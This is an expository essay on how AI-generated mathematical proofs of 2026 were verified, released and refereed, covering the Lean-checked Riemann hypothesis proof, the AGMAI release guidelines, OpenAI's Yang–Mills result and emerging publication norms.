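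Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Another reason for doubt was that this one came from an employee of a company that had recently sold shares to the public. But outsiders could test the proof without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, and they finished testing it in about a day.

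Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, traces the checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on November 21:

- Does the formal statement match the real problem? The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it.
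- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
- Does it prove that statement? Volunteers isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
- Does it exploit a bug in the checker? Several checkers by different people, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last question was serious because Lean's kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. Two of the November checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported file containing only the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

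In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled. The five main theorems, which include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that these theorems use and found no error.

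The generalized hypothesis has slightly weaker support than the original. The Lean communities had certified only the original as of November 26, according to Naru News. Rubinstein's page explains why the Lean statements also express the generalized version, but fewer people have vouched for that match. The kernels accepted both proofs, so any doubt is about the wording of the theorem.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement*, describing it as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad had studied the draft closely for months, and Vakil had planned to wait for more experts to read it. According to Torres, the draft is 940 pages long, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Whether or not those problems are fatal, a long prose proof can remain in doubt after months of study by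 a leading specialist. Alpöge's proof was many times longer and hardly anyone knew how it worked, but it was beyond reasonable doubt by the next day.

### A certified proof that few can explain

Alpöge had predicted that others would quickly simplify the argument, and the code at least became much shorter. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein says it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The compact edition is less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

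A prose explanation was further from complete. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone. Its second version, dated November 22, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements but proves none of them outright. Readers can therefore see how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, but have to rely on Lean for the hardest part, the proof of the inequality itself.

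Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist at Jean Monnet University, wrote in the Lean community's online chat that the argument "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". That breadth is probably the main reason for the difference from OpenAI's 199-page proof, which the inventors of its techniques could read. Alpöge also proved a far stronger theorem, so the comparison is not a fair test of expert-directed work. It does show that a specialist can direct a discovery without being able to explain the result, especially if the model is stronger in the necessary mathematics than the specialist.

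Having a human author is still an advantage. Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest, but points out that people can at least ask Alpöge for help. Readers of OpenAI's October papers had no human author to ask. Alpöge can explain how he arrived at the method and why he expected it to work, though he is less help with the parts Claude worked out.

Lean's checks establish that both theorems are true, and mathematicians can now use them in their own proofs. When the Riemann proof came out, Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. But most of the mathematical work remains. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already follow from the quasi-Riemann theorem. If so, the full proof adds less to what mathematicians can deduce about primes than its fame suggests, and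 much of its value lies in ideas they have yet to extract from it. Aaronson thinks extracting them will probably take years.

### The prize

Like the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보, cited a BBC report of December 2 that the organizers were unsure where the money should go. Alpöge is the obvious candidate, but he has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

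On December 4 the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but named no winner. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that the prize rules date from a time when computers and formal proof were much less developed, but keeps the principles behind them. Those principles require that a proof be correct and that it be broadly accepted because mathematicians understand it. On that view, a Lean certificate meets only the first requirement. Mathematicians who turn the code into a proof that people can follow might also deserve some of the credit, which would make the prize even harder to assign.

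The institute has time to decide. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny before a committee considers it. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. Alpöge has not yet written the paper that would start the two-year wait.

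## Outside experts as advisers and referees

Outsiders could check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because he had released all the code and experts had already vetted the formal statement. Most AI results are harder to check. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of senior mathematicians and physicists helped with this work. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) advised AI companies on how to release their results. A separate committee of five refereed OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics.

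### How the advisory group began

On September 21, OpenAI announced that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had also solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it gave no details. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians. The group introduced itself the same day, and its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release these results.

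According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. The group's nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They accept no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Wood said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the group would advise any AI company that wanted help.

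*Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) says that OpenAI proposed the board in response to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement endorsed by nearly 8,000 mathematicians. Hairer writes that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He also warns that nine people cannot represent a divided profession, that companies can ignore them, and that a company's publicity staff can put a favorable spin on whatever they write. He joined anyway because, he argues, mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain about poor scholarship afterward.

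Jerome Buzzi, who replied to Hairer's post, doubted that the companies lacked advice. He argued that if they had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help meet them. He thought mathematicians should put their energy into organizing themselves.

### Two sets of rules

AGMAI was only eight days old when it published its recommendations on September 29, but more than 600 people had already answered its survey about OpenAI's unreleased results. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people chose whether to reply, so the survey is only a rough guide to what mathematicians want.

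The rules depend on whether anybody understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the traditional norms apply, which means posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Khanna, Putterman and Song's spanning tree paper is an example.

The company must follow stricter rules if the people who prompted the model don't understand its proof. These rules arguably apply to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though it has a human author, because he released it before he had mastered the mathematics.

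Under the stricter rules, a company should search the literature and cite the papers that introduced the ideas in each proof, even if its model found those ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepts that current models may not reach the standard expected of a mathematician, but wants companies to do the best they can with them, because otherwise every reader has to do the same cleanup.

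The papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, where each paper has a permanent identifier and a record of changes. For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Where possible, it should also supply a Lean proof, with a separate statement file that Comparator can use.

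For a large release, AGMAI also wants a document that explains how the company chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. Difficulty matters because success rates can vary widely between kinds of problems. If a model solves 90 of 100 minor problems and one of 100 famous ones, its overall success rate is 45.5%, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how it does on famous problems.

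Finally, companies should pay for the work of understanding what they release, in proportion to its importance and complexity, but they should not direct that work. AGMAI wants nonprofit institutions that already distribute research funding to decide who gets the money.

### What OpenAI did a week later

OpenAI wrote on October 6 that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice for its release of 372 results. It followed some recommendations much more closely than others:

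| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Papers had citations, but a specialist found many of them irrelevant in one prominent proof; OpenAI promised improvements |
| Write conventional, readable papers | Readers found the quality very uneven; OpenAI promised improvements |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and was exploring alternatives |
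| Publish prompts and reasoning summaries for each result | Ten of each |
| Publish the time and cost for each result | An average, equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Supply Lean proofs as far as possible | Complete for about 156 of 372 results by October 10, with more promised |
| Explain the choice of problems and count comparable failures | A total of about 4,000 attempts, but no explanation of the choice |
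| Fund human understanding through existing nonprofits | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, with details to follow |

OpenAI could easily have closed several of these gaps by publishing more information, without doing any new mathematics. It presumably had the prompts and running times for all 372 results, and it must have known how it chose the problems.

A clearer paper would have taken longer to write, and AGMAI had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible. But the Unique Games manuscript's file name includes the date September 23, nearly two weeks before the release. If the model wrote it then, OpenAI had time to attempt a clearer version. Dana Moshkovitz's trouble with the published paper suggests that OpenAI either didn't try or didn't succeed.

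The release partly supports both Hairer and Buzzi. OpenAI gave no attempt count with its August results, so the October total was an improvement, and AGMAI's advice probably contributed to it. But OpenAI did not need advice from nine eminent mathematicians to know that papers should be readable and cite their sources.

### Should companies solve these problems at all?

AGMAI first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models that other researchers cannot use. Its recommendations then covered what companies should do if they continued this testing anyway. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, welcomed the recommendations and particularly emphasized the request to stop.

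OpenAI declined. It argued in its October announcement that evaluating internal models on mathematics helps it develop better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

The Association for Human Mathematics made this refusal central to its objection. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's main position. The association also denied that the release advanced mathematics, arguing that mathematicians have their own view of what counts as progress. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

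The Association is right that OpenAI ignored the request, and a company that cites its advisers should acknowledge when it has rejected their advice. But AGMAI did not oppose the release itself. Its first principle is that a company with significant results should publish them responsibly and soon. Keeping OpenAI's proofs secret would have left mathematicians working for months on problems that were already solved.

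Aaronson replied that the Association speaks for its members and not for mathematicians in general. He compared its complaint that nobody had asked for the work to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all those new identities. He thought the critics had given no reason why leaving problems to humans would serve the public rather than the careers of some mathematicians. He also thought a ban would soon be unenforceable, because anyone with a subscription would have similar abilities.

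This answers the Association better than it answers AGMAI, which asked only that companies not attack problems with models that nobody else has, not that anyone leave the problems unsolved. A handful of companies could follow such a rule, and specialists would then get a new model at the same time as everyone else. The benefit might be brief, though. If a public model can settle a famous conjecture from one prompt, somebody will probably try that the day the model is released, and that person may be less able than OpenAI to check the answer.

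### What the Yang–Mills proof established

DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that in late October OpenAI announced three results and gave each a team of outside experts, called shepherds. The teams were to verify the proofs, write explanations, check the credit given to earlier work and decide how to make the material public. One result settled several linked conjectures in analysis, and another refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The third was about Yang–Mills theory.

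Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed this theory in 1954. DoNews introduces the idea with clocks. If every clock moves forward an hour, the time differences between cities stay the same, but if each city resets its clock independently, a traveler needs to know how to convert one city's time into the next's. In physics, every point in space and time has something like a clock hand, and a field supplies the conversions between neighboring points. In electromagnetism a single hand turns around a dial, while in Yang–Mills theory the turns can go in several directions and their order matters. As a result, the particles that carry the force also act on one another.

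Physicists have used such theories for decades, and their predictions agree with experiments. The problem is that nobody had proved that the four-dimensional quantum version makes mathematical sense. To predict a quantity $O$, physicists average it over every possible field $A$:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\,dA}{\int e^{-S(A)}\,dA}.$$

The number $S(A)$, called the action, determines how much each field counts in the average. But a field has values at infinitely many points, and an integral over infinitely many variables has no obvious meaning.

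One way around this is to replace space and time with a finite grid, which makes the number of variables finite. Mathematicians then have to make the grid finer. A prediction that is 3.1 at a grid spacing of 0.1, 3.01 at 0.01 and 3.001 at 0.001 is approaching 3, while one that goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 has no limit. To prove that the theory exists, they have to show that all its predictions can converge together and that the resulting theory obeys the rules of quantum mechanics and relativity.

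OpenAI's model proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists in this sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. "Pure" means that the theory contains the particles that carry the force but no matter particles such as quarks.

This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has positive mass. The equations seem to describe particles with no mass, which troubled physicists from the start. According to DoNews, Wolfgang Pauli found similar equations before Yang and Mills but did not publish them because he could not believe in such particles. With a mass gap of size $m$, the influence of one point on another at distance $r$ falls off roughly like $e^{-mr}$, in suitable units, so forces have a short range. The mass gap was still unproven in mid-November, according to *I spoke to seven physics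 experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026).

OpenAI also claimed more than the pure theory. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* lists results on quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and on theories that would complete the Standard Model of particle physics. (KITP is the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, California.)

### How the committee refereed it

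David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, chaired the committee. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem with Witten.

On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof agreed with the standard ones in mathematics and physics, and whether the Lean version matched the prose version. They relied on Lean to check the individual steps.

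In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and on that basis accepted that the proof does what OpenAI had announced.

A formal theorem can be too weak. As a crude example, suppose it states only that a quantum theory with certain symmetries exists. A theory in which particles never affect one another might satisfy it, and physicists have long known how to construct such theories. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would have almost nothing to do with the strong force. The fault in OpenAI's theorem was subtler, and only people who knew the physics well could be expected to notice it.

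However, the committee found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. OpenAI had announced the result about four weeks after AGMAI asked companies to search the literature so that they would credit earlier work.

Acceptance also did not mean that people understood the proof. According to the subheading of *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026), nobody can fully make sense of it. The committee plans meetings to help physicists understand the work, first for an extended group and eventually for the wider community.

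### The argument over withholding the proof

The committee held back proof materials while it reviewed them, and other scientists objected. It argued that a short, fixed delay would let the public see a proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. Without such an explanation, for example, readers might have thought OpenAI's first formal theorem settled more than it did.

But the delay applied only to the evidence. OpenAI had already announced the result in October, so for weeks other experts could read the claim but not examine all the material behind it. It would be better if companies delayed the announcement too.

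Douglas and colleagues conceded to their critics that the group that applies such a policy should not also set it. They want physicists to debate the question openly, preferably under a professional society, and promised not to delay any release in the meantime. On November 25 they published all of OpenAI's remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and noting any problems they already knew about.

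About a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee had assessed only the first submission. A reader who hears that leading physicists accepted OpenAI's work could easily assume, wrongly, that this includes the claims about quarks and the Standard Model.

### Papers from outside the companies

AGMAI wrote its rules for companies with money and staff, but anyone with an AI subscription can now produce a plausible proof. By June 2026, journal editors were complaining about large numbers of convincing AI-generated papers that turned out to be wrong, according to the journalist Siobhan Roberts, quoted in Simanaitis (2026).

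Most mathematicians post their preprints on the arXiv server, whose moderators screen papers but do not referee them. Douglas and colleagues cite its practice of holding submissions for a few days as a precedent for their own delay. In January 2023 arXiv announced that authors should disclose significant use of AI text generators and may not list an AI tool as an author. It also reminded them that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced it. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, partly because AI had made them easy to write. The change did not affect papers that prove new theorems.

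Journals have mostly taken the same approach to authorship. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many of them follow, wrote in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. OpenAI's October papers list no human authors, so a journal with this rule could not publish one until a person agreed to be its author. The rule is useful because it requires a person to understand the work, or at least take responsibility for it, before it is published.

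Mathematicians have also proposed their own norms in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which is based on the view that proofs should provide understanding as well as certainty. The declaration grew out of a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. A summary by the London Mathematical Society lists duties for individual researchers, including disclosing their use of AI and taking responsibility for the correctness of their results. The declaration also calls for peer review of all papers, and for public funding and legal resources to help universities compete with companies.

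Disclosure is easy to require, but it doesn't help an editor decide whether a proof is right. Holding authors responsible for their proofs works less well for amateurs than for professionals. A mathematician with a reputation to lose has a strong reason to check a proof before signing it. Someone like Liam Price may be honest and still unable to tell whether the model's proof is correct. Price's proof about primitive sets was excellent, so a rule excluding people who can't judge their own results would exclude some good mathematics.

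A Lean proof gives such people a better chance, particularly if the formal statement is already in a library that experts have vetted. An editor can then confirm with almost no effort that the theorem is true, and leave the referees to judge whether it is new and worth explaining. This doesn't work for a subject whose definitions nobody has written in Lean. The Yang–Mills committee has received several submissions from other people who work on the four-dimensional theory. It will review them as time permits but cannot promise to look at every one.

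### The Harvard summit

On October 22 and 23, two weeks after OpenAI's release, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA). They proposed closer ties with AI companies, the opposite of what the Association for Human Mathematics wanted. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for long-term partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with mathematicians guiding them and particular attention to students and other trainees. The aims include new discoveries, human understanding and AI safety.

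The practical proposals include having departments offer joint appointments and flexible leave, so that people can move between universities and industry, and set up regular internships for students. These arrangements would give more mathematicians access to strong models, and might give companies more people who can recognize a missing citation. But a specialist who works part-time for a company, or hopes to, is less independent as a referee of its results. AGMAI avoids this problem by refusing payment, though unpaid work is hard to sustain on a large scale.

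The participants also want universities to change what they reward. Mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. This makes less sense when a model can find the proof with little human effort, and gives people little reason to spend months explaining a proof that a company has already published. The participants therefore recommend that hiring and promotion committees treat turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution. They also want committees to value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI result, which should reassure researchers like Fei and Wang, who were still students when they rushed to publish ahead of OpenAI.

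They suggest that large author groups state who did which part, as laboratory scientists often do. If the roles are not clearly separate, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail and answer for its claims. Neither a Lean check nor a review by another model removes that responsibility. They also want to preserve ways to contribute to mathematics without AI.

The participants acknowledge that many of their proposed changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, who also have the expertise to check AI proofs.

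### Who pays, and can review keep pace?

Journals rarely pay referees, so universities, which employ most of them, effectively cover the cost. This arrangement worked because writing a good paper took much longer than checking it, and most authors also refereed other people's work. A company that releases hundreds of papers without refereeing any strains it.

If two referees each spent a week on each of the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI's first withdrawals, the checking would take 1,438 weeks, or about 28 years of work for one person. At an illustrative rate of $3,000 a week, it would cost about $4.3 million. Leech and colleagues' estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result implies that the computing for all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, if failures cost as much as successes. Checking the papers could therefore cost more than producing them, especially since a long technical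 proof would probably take a referee more than a week.

This is a good argument for AGMAI's proposal that companies should pay. The amount would be small for a company that spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes alone. If existing nonprofits distributed the money, a company could not choose its own referees. OpenAI's promise to fund workshops is a start, but workshops on major results would not pay anyone to check the several hundred less famous papers.

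Money can't quickly produce more experts, though, and models are improving much faster than universities can train people. Kagan-Kans describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished problems that would take a leading researcher about a day. Contributors had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project for the test. In September, leading models solved about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

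Expert review probably can't keep pace if every paper needs a full human reading, but it may if experts concentrate on the questions only they can answer. The Riemann proof needed no full reading, because Mathlib already contained the right statement. For Yang–Mills theory, the committee first had to spend weeks working out what a correct formal statement would require. The Harvard participants recommend that subject experts guide the construction of reusable formal libraries. This would take the experts a lot of time at first, but once they have agreed on a definition of Yang–Mills theory, anyone who later claims to have proved the mass gap can use it.
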